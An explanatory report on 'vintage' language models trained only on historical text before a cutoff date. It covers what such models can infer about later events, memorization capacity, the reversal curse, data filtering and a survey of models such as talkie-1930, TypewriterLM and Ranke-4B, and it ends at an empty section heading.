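# What a language model can know beyond its training data: evidence from models trained only on historical text

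## What does it mean to ask what a model could know?

A vintage language model is a language model trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date. If the date is the end of 1930, the training text should contain nothing about the Second World War, the transistor or the structure of DNA. Researchers know what came later, so they can ask the model about it and see how much it can work out from the earlier text alone. These models are also called "history LMs" and "time-locked models". In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen (2026) took the lack of a settled name as a sign of how new the field is.

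This report uses "know" in a limited sense: a model knows a fact if it reliably states the fact when asked or assigns it a high probability. What a model *could* know also includes anything that some amount of reasoning could derive from the training text, whether or not a particular model succeeds at that reasoning.

### How a language model comes by its answers

The survey *History, Development, and Principles of Large Language Models* (2024) defines a language model as a model that assigns probabilities to units of language, such as words and sentences. In practice the units are tokens, usually words or parts of words. During training, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next token would have received a slightly higher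 probability. After training on billions of tokens, the model can write by repeatedly picking a likely next token and adding it to the text.

This stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with four more questions, as an exam paper would. In post-training, developers train the base model further on sample questions and answers, and often on ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions or reasons at length. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, released their vintage model TypewriterLM as both a base model and a post-trained model.

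A model can also learn something new from its prompt without further training, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt contains three coded words with their solutions and then a fourth coded word, a capable model will often decode the fourth. The model's weights don't change, so it can't use what it learned once the prompt is gone. A tester can therefore give a vintage model a fact from after its training cutoff and see what the model infers from it.

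The knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text is meant to be in the training data, though later text can get in. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date up to which the model demonstrates knowledge. The effective cutoff can differ from one part of the training data to another. According to the research institute Ai2, the team fed models successive dated versions of the same documents and looked for the point at which the models began to predict the text less well.

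### Why an ordinary model cannot settle the question

A present-day chatbot can correctly derive the slowing of moving clocks from the constancy of the speed of light, but so do thousands of textbooks, many of them in its training data. The model may have reasoned from the premise or reworded a familiar page, and the output would look the same either way. The Great Depression is a worse case, because hindsight shapes the question as well as the answer. A model asked to pick out the alarming figures of 1929 has been trained on decades of economic history that identify them.

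Researchers often call this problem contamination or lookahead bias. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Lookahead bias means wrongly crediting a model with foresight about events that its training data already described. Luo and colleagues write that "any apparent foresight could simply be memorized hindsight".

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that telling a modern model to forget later knowledge does not reliably work, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model told to write as if it were 2019 might advise against buying a cruise line without mentioning a pandemic. Breen similarly argues that a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln changes some of its diction but is still a 2026 chatbot built to please present-day users.

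Language models can sometimes write about discoveries that nobody has yet made. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) notes that, during work on the paper, frontier models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem about polynomial maps. Nobody had written that counterexample down before. A popular view nonetheless holds that there is nothing to test. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* explains that models "can only output text based on what's in their training dataset", and so cannot write about breakthroughs that have yet to happen. The quoted claim is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because proving a new theorem can be "based on" the training data just as copying an old one is. Mathematics is a special case, though, because existing text can already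 contain everything needed to solve a problem, and text from before 1930 did not contain everything needed to work out most of what happened afterward.

### Three kinds of later truth

Whether a model could have known a fact depends first on how that fact relates to its training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues classify statements absent from the training data by the probability that they are true given that data. This probability can be close to 1, close to 0, or between two limits, α and β. With some adjustment, their scheme sorts facts that became known after the training data ends into three kinds.

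Some later truths follow from what people had already recorded. Astronomers in 1930 knew the motions of the earth and moon well enough to calculate the total solar eclipse that crossed Europe on 11 August 1999, so a model with their tables and enough computation could do the same. Uzunoglu and colleagues call statements of this kind "obvious", but many of them are not. The Jacobian counterexample also follows from mathematics that was long in print, and it took decades to find. Their probability measures what the data settle but leaves out how much work it takes to see it, which is the interesting part for a test of reasoning.

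The record makes other truths only likely. Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic alone in 1927, and aircraft were gaining range year by year. A careful reader in 1930 could have given good odds that aeroplanes would one day carry paying passengers across the ocean, as they did from 1939, but would also have given good odds to some things that never happened. Uzunoglu and colleagues calculate that if each statement a model proposes has a probability *p* of being true, the model produces on average *p*/(1 − *p*) true statements for every false one. That is one discovery per error when *p* is one half, and one for every nine errors when *p* is one in ten. A model that tries to state truths of this kind must therefore often be wrong, and a list of its correct statements means little unless its false ones are reported too.

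The rest depend on observations or choices that nobody had yet made. In earlier work, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala called facts that a model can learn only from observation "arbitrary", and Uzunoglu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the publication of *The Shining* in 1977. No rule determines that date, so a model has to be told it. The craters on the far side of the moon also belong in this group, because they existed in 1930 but no one photographed them until 1959. A model can learn such facts only if someone has recorded them, and the record is always incomplete. As Gizmodo's *Talkie Is a 'Vintage LLM' Trained on Pre-1930 Data* remarks, no model could ever hold everything about the state of the world in 1930.

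A model cannot work out anything in this third group, however much it reasons. Suppose two possible histories share every document up to the end of 1930, but the novel comes out in 1977 in one and in 1978 in the other. A model trained on those documents would be the same in both histories, so whatever year it gives is wrong in at least one of them.

"Could it have known?" therefore has three answers: yes, given enough reasoning; only as a probability; and no. A right answer means something different in each case. When a vintage model repeatedly gets truths of the third kind right, the likely explanation is temporal leakage, in which information from after the cutoff reached the model. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) drew that conclusion when a version of talkie-1930, a model trained on pre-1931 English, named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936.

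Real questions tend to mix these kinds. Newspapers in 1930 carried plenty of worry about Germany's eastern border, so a model trained on them might rate a new European war as likely, but it could not work out from them that the war would begin on 1 September 1939. For scientific theories, people disagree even about which kind a question belongs to. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. The answer depends largely on how far the physics of 1911 already determined the theory.

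### Measuring surprise

For truths that the record makes only more or less likely, marking answers right or wrong throws away most of the information. Researchers would rather see the odds. A language model supplies something close to that, because it gives a probability to any sentence put in front of it: multiply together the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The result is a tiny number, so it is usual to take its natural logarithm and drop the minus sign. This is the negative log-likelihood, in units called nats. Luo and colleagues turn it into bits per byte as follows:

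bits per byte = negative log-likelihood in nats ÷ (ln 2 × number of bytes in the text)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits, and each bit represents a halving of the probability. Dividing by the number of bytes (one per letter, space or punctuation mark in plain English text) makes long and short sentences comparable. It also allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. This matters for TypewriterLM because its developers built its 32,000-token vocabulary from the historical text to keep modern words out.

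A small difference in bits per byte can mean a large difference in the probability a model gives a whole sentence. If a model scores 1.0 bits per byte on a 100-byte sentence, the total is 100 bits, or about 69 nats, so the model gave the sentence a probability of 2^−100. A second model that scores 1.5 has a total of 150 bits and gave the sentence a probability of 2^−150, which is lower by a factor of 2^50, or about a million billion.

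The measure's weakness is that it scores the wording along with the event. A model that was nearly certain someone would fly in space would still score high on the letters of "Yuri Gagarin", because the name is a truth of the third kind, and on any word coined after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues reduce one source of noise by scoring only the description of an event and its year, and not the stock phrase that introduces them, but the names are still scored. A high score on one sentence is therefore weak evidence that a model gave the event itself a low probability. Comparisons across many events, or between models on the same events, are stronger evidence.

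### Where the idea came from

The word "vintage" comes from *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk by Owain Evans, who directs the Berkeley research group Truthful AI and had co-written a 2022 paper on forecasting world events with neural networks. Evans defines a vintage model as one trained on text, and possibly images, up to a particular date. The date could be 2019, which Evans calls the easier case, or 1900, or even 200 AD. The transcript is undated, but Evans treats 2024 as the present.

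Evans's first use for them is backtesting, a practice from finance in which a forecasting method is tested on past events whose outcomes are known. The test would take a model with a 2019 cutoff, add search tools and training meant to make it a good forecaster, and score its forecasts for the years to 2024. Evans was less interested in whether the model would predict a pandemic than in whether, once evidence of one began to arrive, it could forecast the next six months, which human forecasters often got wrong. That emphasis is sensible, because no reasoning from 2019 text could have predicted when the outbreak would begin, but its course could partly be inferred from early case counts in the prompt.

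The second use is to test invention. Evans proposed asking a model with a 1989 cutoff to reinvent good ideas of the following 35 years, and listed the web, quantum computing, blockchains, transformers (the design behind today's language models) and behavioural economics. Such a test can easily go wrong, because some ideas on the list predate the cutoff. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, a founding work of behavioural economics, in 1979, and David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer in 1985, so the model could recite both. Blockchains and transformers are safer choices. Evans also suggested a harder version with a cutoff of 1600, before Newton's laws, probability theory and evolution.

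Other proposed uses were humanistic, such as talking with a simulated person of 1700, or training models that combine Western and Chinese texts no single scholar of the time had read. Evans also suggested measuring how surprising a new work, such as special relativity or a Shakespeare play, was to a model trained on everything before it.

A base model learns "to imitate text, not to say true things", so a system meant to make good forecasts or find new laws needs examples of success for training and testing. Human judges can supply these examples, though judging is hard when the output is a new theory. Algorithms can supply them in games such as chess, where the rules determine who won. The remaining source is history, and vintage models are a way to use it.

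Evans was frank about the obstacles:

- **Quantity.** A model might need 50 trillion words. Evans thought much of the best material, such as scientific papers and encyclopedias, existed by 1990 or even 1900, and that the missing chatter of social media might not matter for science. Practical engineering knowledge that nobody wrote down is a more serious gap.
- **Leakage.** Zero leakage is impossible, in Evans's view, because "there's a shadow of the future on past data": what people chose to preserve reflects what they later cared about. A very low level would do.
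- **Cost.** A leading model might cost upwards of $200 million to train.

To get enough text, Evans proposed having a weaker model trained on clean 1900 material write paraphrases to train a better one, so that no modern model is used to produce the data. To reduce cost, Evans proposed training in date order and splitting the run. A single run would go up to 2021, then one branch would make further passes over the same text while the other continued to 2024. Evans also suggested a cheaper substitute, a single model trained on everything with a date attached to each document, which a user could prompt for a given year. Evans conceded that this would not be a true vintage model, since later knowledge might affect its answers.

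Others were already building dated models for narrower reasons. In 2024 *Time Machine GPT*, by Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, presented a series of models designed to contain no information about facts or changes in language after their cutoff dates. The series comprised twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a set of Polish vintage models. Larger models with much earlier cutoffs followed, including TypewriterLM and the Ranke-4B family, whose cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946. Talkie-1930, which Levine and colleagues believed in April 2026 to be the largest vintage model yet, had 260 billion tokens of text. Even if every token were a whole word, that would be about half of one percent of Evans's figure of 50 trillion words.

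## Which answers does a model store, and which does it work out?

Talkie-1930's 260 billion training tokens are few by Evans's standard, but they still contain far more than the model can store. The model learns some facts and some general ways of producing an answer, and a test of foresight depends on telling the two apart. The best evidence on how each arises comes from modern models whose training data researchers could search or change.

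### How much text fits in a model

Everything a model retains from training is in its weights, also called parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much one parameter can hold. They trained models on random text so that correct outputs could come only from storage, not from reasoning. They drew each token at random from a list of 2,048, so each one carried log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, and earlier tokens didn't help predict the next. A sequence of 64 tokens therefore held 704 bits. If a trained model gave that sequence a probability of 2^−100, only 100 bits of uncertainty remained, so the model must have stored the other 604.

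In one experiment, researchers trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of random data. The amount a model stored rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Across sixteen model shapes, the average was 3.51 bits with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the number of bits in each weight added very little storage.

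Other set-ups give figures lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li earlier estimated about 2, using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same general method with random labels and got about 0.8. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a finished model, and found up to 2, which is a lower bound because training was short. The 3.6 figure also comes from models at least 650 times smaller than talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters.

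For a question as coarse as whether the text fits, the disagreement turns out not to matter. At 3.6 bits per parameter the sum is:

13 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 46.8 billion bits, or about 5.9 gigabytes

46.8 billion bits ÷ 260 billion tokens = 0.18 bits per token

Suppose a token averages four bytes and a good model needs about one bit to encode each byte of unfamiliar prose. The corpus then holds around 4 bits per token, more than twenty times what the model can store. The table repeats this calculation for other capacities. Its last row assumes that every bit of every 16-bit weight stores only training text, which is impossible.

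| Bits stored per parameter | Total for 13 billion parameters | Room per training token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1.3 gigabytes | 0.04 bits |
| 2 | 3.3 gigabytes | 0.10 bits |
| 3.6 | 5.9 gigabytes | 0.18 bits |
| 16 | 26 gigabytes | 0.80 bits |

Even the last row falls short by a factor of five, so the model has to compress and lose a great deal of information.

Morris and colleagues also repeated the experiment with real web text and found that prediction of unseen text began to improve only when the training set held more information than the model could store. One explanation they offer is that a model with no room left for separate items has to share information between them, and this shared information carries over to new text. With the largest training sets, the models reproduced passages from training hardly more often than passages they had never seen. However, the team had carefully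 removed duplicates, while real corpora contain repeated text, which has a large effect on what a model keeps.

### Which facts survive

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of published works and others fewer than 50. An automated system then checked the titles, authors, dates and other details against library catalogues. For the 16 models with a conventional design and a known size, the team fitted the quality of the references with one formula:

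quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The curve is S-shaped. At the bottom, models produce plausible but made-up references. In the middle, each tenfold increase in *P* adds a roughly constant amount to quality, as does each tenfold increase in *S*. At the top, quality levels off. Together, *P* and *S* explained 60% of the variation in quality across four model families, and 74% to 94% within a single family.

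Smith and colleagues explain the pattern by analogy to a noisy signal. A model holds more facts than it has separate directions to represent them, so the facts overlap and interfere. Frequent repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. They present this explanation as consistent with the data but don't claim that the data rule out others. They also counted the number of works on a topic, which is only a rough guide to how often any one reference appeared in training. *LMEnt* (2025) used a closer measure, counting mentions of the people and things that each fact involves. It found that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets. When a fact appears in training may also matter.

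The effect of model size is clearest for more obscure facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, choosing answers that nobody could derive. A typical answer is the founding year of a minor museum. A model might guess that the museum was founded between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right year from the roughly 500 possibilities takes about 9 bits of information. Across 93 models with published weights, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit). Some of that fit results from the selection of questions, because Li dropped those that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed.

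On reasoning tests, small new models now match much larger old ones. But on obscure facts, Li found that the estimated monthly gain was about a tenth of what the reasoning trend would predict, and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training methods can fit more skill into the same number of weights, but storing an arbitrary date still takes 9 bits. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) moved rare knowledge into memory banks outside the main network, and small models with these banks matched ordinary models with twice as many parameters.

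A vintage model does not necessarily retain every fact in its corpus. It may be unable to recall a measurement that appeared in one physics journal in 1905, but it will almost certainly have retained a proverb that thousands of books repeat. Before testing whether the model can draw a conclusion, a tester should check that it can state the premises.

### Where skills come from

A model may store facts roughly in proportion to how often they appear in its training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it stores solved problems the same way, by looking for the documents that influenced particular answers.

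The direct method would be to delete a document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. That is hopelessly expensive for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with an influence function:

influence of document *x* on an answer = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*x*, θ)

In the formula, which is easiest to read from right to left, θ stands for the model's weights. The term ∇L(*x*, θ) is the direction in which document *x* pushes the weights during training. *H* describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold the weights in place, so multiplying by its inverse estimates how far the weights would move. The first term converts that movement into a change in *f*, which measures how well the model predicts the answer. *H* is far too large to calculate for models of this size, so the team used an approximation. As a check, they removed the most influential documents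 from a smaller training set and trained again. Accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random.

They applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and to a sample of five million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones on two-step arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations.

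For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time, compared with 7.4% for mathematical questions. The larger model's figures were 30% and zero. In part of the same sample, the team found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that ranked outside the top 500, so missing text doesn't explain the difference. Documents that showed the method did rank highly. For 16 of the 20 slope questions put to the smaller model, and all 20 put to the larger, the top 100 documents included code or equations for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas the influential documents for factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next.

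Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that their result could have another explanation. They sampled only a small part of the training data, and the documents that mattered most for reasoning might have been too rare to appear in the sample. They think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, which seems right. The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation, because the models could already do them at least 80% of the time and each can be solved by a fixed procedure. There is no such procedure for judging from newspapers whether a bank will fail, and the study does not show how a model would learn to do it.

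Later work tested the idea by changing the training data, which gives stronger evidence than estimating the data's influence. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) first trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms. Particular kinds of sequence improved particular reasoning skills in later training. These sequences describe nothing in the world, so at least some skill can come from text that contains no facts. Li's finding that skills compress but obscure facts do not also supports this.

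The kind of text matters as well as the amount. In the rankings by Ruis and colleagues, computer code was heavily over-represented among the documents that influenced reasoning, and material from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, appeared about ten times as often as expected by chance. A corpus from before 1931 has neither, so arithmetic primers and worked examples in textbooks would have to take their place.

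### Conclusions that no document states

Besides recalling a fact or applying a method, a model may combine information from several training documents to reach a conclusion that none of them contains. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window, the text the model is processing. Its example is the question of who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If a model immediately answers Camilo José Cela, either it saw that pairing in training or it combined two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won that year, without first writing down her birth year.

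Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested a harder version in which the model had to gather thousands of clues. They gave five large cities meaningless labels, so that Paris became "City 50337". Then they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. Each example gave the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a known one, such as the roughly 16,900 km from City 50337 to Sydney. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the labelled one, and the team added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had already seen.

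Knowing the hidden city's distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second city gives another circle, and a third distance usually leaves only one possible location. No single example contained enough information to identify Paris, so the model had to combine information from several examples during training. It trained once on each of 25,225 examples, about 5,000 for each hidden city. The team ran this training ten times with different labels and wordings.

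They then asked the models which city each label stood for, without giving distances in the prompt or letting the models reason in writing. The models named the right city 56% of the time on average. On questions about a typical food, they gave 57% probability to the correct dish when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. Their estimates of new distances to faraway cities were off by an average of 283 km. GPT-4, a stronger model, was off by about 180 km and was also better at identifying the cities. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the team instead put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, still without written reasoning. The models therefore probably inferred the cities during training rather than when they answered.

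The model probably linked the new label to what it already knew about Paris, including its position, because that was a simple way to get thousands of distances right. The link would also let it answer questions about the city's cuisine without further training. But this makes the result weaker evidence of discovery, because the model only had to recognise a familiar place under a new name. In another of the team's tasks, which comes closer to discovery, GPT-3.5 was trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs and could write out the rule behind them, even an unusual one such as *x* + 883. It struggled with rules that both multiplied and added. When each example came from one of two unnamed rules, it did better than chance but usually failed.

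Newer models show the same uneven ability. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) taught GPT-4o descriptions of fictitious chatbots and later trained it on samples of their behaviour. GPT-4o could infer which chatbot had produced the samples, though only for some behaviours, and the smaller GPT-4o mini could not do it at all. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in general as if it belonged to the 19th century, without being told to. Like Breen's chatbot Lincoln, it presumably kept its modern knowledge.

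Combining two facts from different documents can be difficult for a language model. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) found that models could not combine two invented facts they had learned separately, although they sometimes could when one of the facts was real. By early 2026 the strongest models answered many two-step questions about well-known facts, and some three-step ones, without writing out the steps. Writing out the steps avoids much of the difficulty because the model can then use the first answer from its context to work out the second. A vintage model that hasn't been post-trained to reason at length has to do more of this reasoning without written steps.

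Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue from experiments on five models that correct inferences and invented ones come from the same mechanism, the association of concepts that appear together. Suppose that training text describes several residents of one town as speaking Welsh and owning red bicycles. A model may infer that another resident speaks Welsh, which is reasonable, and owns a red bicycle, which isn't. The training text alone may not be enough for the model to distinguish a cause from a coincidence, so a correct forecast from a vintage model could be based on either.

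### Facts that work in only one direction

Models often fail at a much simpler inference, reversing a fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. They used 30 facts of this form, each in 30 wordings, always with the description before the name. The largest GPT-3 model supplied the right name 96.7% of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. With another set of facts, where the name came first in training, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Larger models, more wordings and extra examples of facts in both orders made no difference.

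The team also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. Models easily reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, so the weakness lies in how training stores facts rather than in the model's logic.

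Failing to reverse a statement is an error only if the reverse follows from the original. For example, "a raven is a bird" does not imply that a bird is a raven. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) accordingly defines the reversal curse as a failure to use the proper inverse of a relation, such as "child of" for "parent of". As its title indicates, the problem is less severe in masked diffusion models, a different type of language model.

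Three years later, the reversal curse still affects ordinary training. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma-3 4B, a Google model, scored near zero on reversed facts after standard next-token training. When they hid words in each passage and trained the model to restore them, accuracy rose to 45% for invented celebrities and 16.7% for comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to zero if they never hid the item that the reversed question would ask for.

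The model's internal states for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and a simple statistical test could not distinguish the difference between them from the difference between a fact and an unrelated one. The improved model seems to have stored a second entry for the reverse direction instead of one fact that it could use both ways, though a more complicated internal link remains possible. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a cure that adds regularising examples to the training data without changing the type of model. If that holds for large models trained on natural text, the curse results from the usual way of training and is not a permanent limit.

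Treutlein and colleagues found that models didn't have this problem with functions. After training only to predict outputs from inputs, the models could also recover an input from an output. The team explains that GPT-3.5 already knew how to invert simple functions. It could therefore work out the input, whereas it would have to recall the composer of an invented piece.

Vintage models train on less text than modern ones, so fewer of their facts will appear in both orders, from device to inventor and from inventor to device. When a model fails to name the inventor of a device, a tester should also give it the inventor's name and ask what that person made, before concluding that the corpus lacked the information.

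### What disappears when a subject is removed

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the vintage experiment by removing only one subject from the training text. They wanted models that anyone could download but that lacked certain hazardous biological knowledge, so they compiled a list of technical terms and discarded every document that contained two or more of them. With the stricter of their two filters, this removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% of those in a final stage of higher-quality text. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

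The standard four-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, when chance is 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. They also ran a second test that scored each possible answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options, and the filtered models scored at about chance level. These models did somewhat better on multiple choice, which may be because some answers could still be guessed from the format. The team observed no loss from filtering on general knowledge outside biology, everyday physical reasoning or reading comprehension.

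So the models did not reconstruct the missing subject from the remaining text, and the knowledge was not hidden in their weights. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring it back, although the same training quickly undid a safeguard that suppressed knowledge a model had already learned. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject itself, using about 300 million tokens. This is a good reason to train vintage models from scratch, because a model that has never learned a fact behaves differently from one trained to withhold it.

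The conditions were very different from those in the hidden cities experiment, which may explain why the results differ. Treutlein and colleagues supplied about 5,000 clean clues for each city and almost nothing else, while in the filtered corpus any hints that had slipped through were scattered among hundreds of billions of unrelated tokens. Many of the test questions are also about what particular experiments found, which a model couldn't work out by reasoning from other text. Even the model trained on unfiltered data scored only about 50% on the original test, so the study doesn't rule out that a much stronger model could reconstruct missing facts when they follow from the rest of the text.

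The filtered models could still read and apply technical biology when the team supplied the missing facts. Given a research abstract that contained the answer, they did well on a set of 1,000 questions about such abstracts. This is encouraging for tests that put a later discovery in a vintage model's prompt.

In a side experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the final stage of training, expecting scores on the hazardous subject to fall further, but the scores often rose. The documents should have taught nothing true, and the team suspects that familiarity with the subject's vocabulary helped the models exploit quirks of the test. A vintage model could beat chance on multiple-choice questions about later science in the same way, so a score above chance may not show that it knows the science.

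Filtering is less certain to be free of side effects when it removes more text. *Deep Ignorance* found none after removing less than a tenth of its data, using tests chosen to be far from the removed subject, whereas a 1930 cutoff removes nearly everything on the internet. *DETER* (2026) assumes that any filter leaves in some text that teaches the unwanted subject, and that a stricter filter removes more of the abilities developers want to keep. It therefore also suppresses the subject repeatedly during training.

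It also matters how much text a filter removes at a time. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tried to remove a model's medical ability while keeping its ability in biology, and filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. Its results suggest that models can learn effectively from short runs of tokens inside documents that are mostly about something else. Removing those runs by discarding whole documents would also remove a lot of harmless text. In a historical corpus, one such run could be a modern editor's preface to a Victorian novel.

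## How is a model built that knows nothing after a given year?

Having a finished modern model imitate the past would be much easier than cutting modern prefaces out of thousands of scanned books. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tried this in two ways in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, starting with prompting. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. They then dated the results with a small model they had trained to estimate when a passage was published. Its estimates clustered in the early twentieth century for the real books, but in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. Including twenty sample passages in the prompt worked no better than including one.

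Fine-tuning worked better. After further training on about 2,000 period passages, the smaller GPT-4o mini fooled the automatic judge, but people were harder to fool. In a separate experiment, expert readers saw four answers to a question, one from a period book and three from models, and tried to pick the real one. They picked it 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time.

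A more convincing imitation might even be worse for a test of foresight, because the fine-tuned model still has a century of later events in its weights, and good period prose makes their influence harder to notice. Attempts to hide the knowledge can also give it away. Depending on the model, up to a fifth of answers included a disclaimer, such as that something "is not yet known" in 1914. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot un-know the war that followed, so they trained the Ranke-4B models from scratch.

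Underwood and colleagues also tested a model of this kind, GPT-1914, which has 774 million parameters and was trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. It matched the period's style closely, though its passages made less sense than GPT-4o's. The computing would have cost about $1,440, so a university department could afford to train a small model like it, and most of the difficulty is in the text rather than the computing.

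### Choosing a date and finding text

Developers choose a cutoff year for legal or historical reasons. Levine and colleagues ended talkie-1930's training data at the end of 1930 because works up to that date are in the public domain in the United States. Luo and colleagues chose 1913 for TypewriterLM because it is the last year before the First World War. The Ranke-4B family has five cutoffs, which daily.dev lists as 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, so a researcher can ask the same question of models from before and after the crash of 1929 or the Second World War. GPT-1900, by the developer Michael Hla, is meant to use only text from before 1900, and so from before quantum theory and relativity.

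| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff | Post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 | old reference works, then modern models as judge and conversation partner |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | end of 1913 | answers limited to words from old source passages |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 | pre-cutoff text only, according to its makers |
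| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | about 22 billion tokens | before 1900, with exceptions | 32,489 conversation pairs, then training on physics problems |

GPT-1900 exists in several versions, which differ in the dates of their training text. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a page on a site where developers publish models, describes a strict version and notes that the standard base model includes some data from after 1900. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes a chat version that had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. Reports of GPT-1900 results therefore need to name the version used.

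The models also learned from different kinds of sources. Talkie-1930 learned from English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. TypewriterLM's corpus lists ten collections, but 97.7% of its tokens come from one of them, the digitised books of Harvard's libraries. Records of the British Parliament supply 0.36%, and the Royal Society's scientific papers supply 0.13%, or 70 million tokens. The Harvard books include works of science, so the corpus contains more than 70 million tokens of science, but mostly in book form. A result that appeared only in a journal may well be missing. Most of the text dates from the nineteenth century.

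Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. In April 2026 they were training a larger successor to talkie-1930, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, and hoped to release it that summer. It doesn't seem to have come out by early December. The project's Hugging Face list has only the 13-billion-parameter base model, its chat version, and a modern counterpart with the same architecture and training compute, trained on web text.

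### Transcribing the pages

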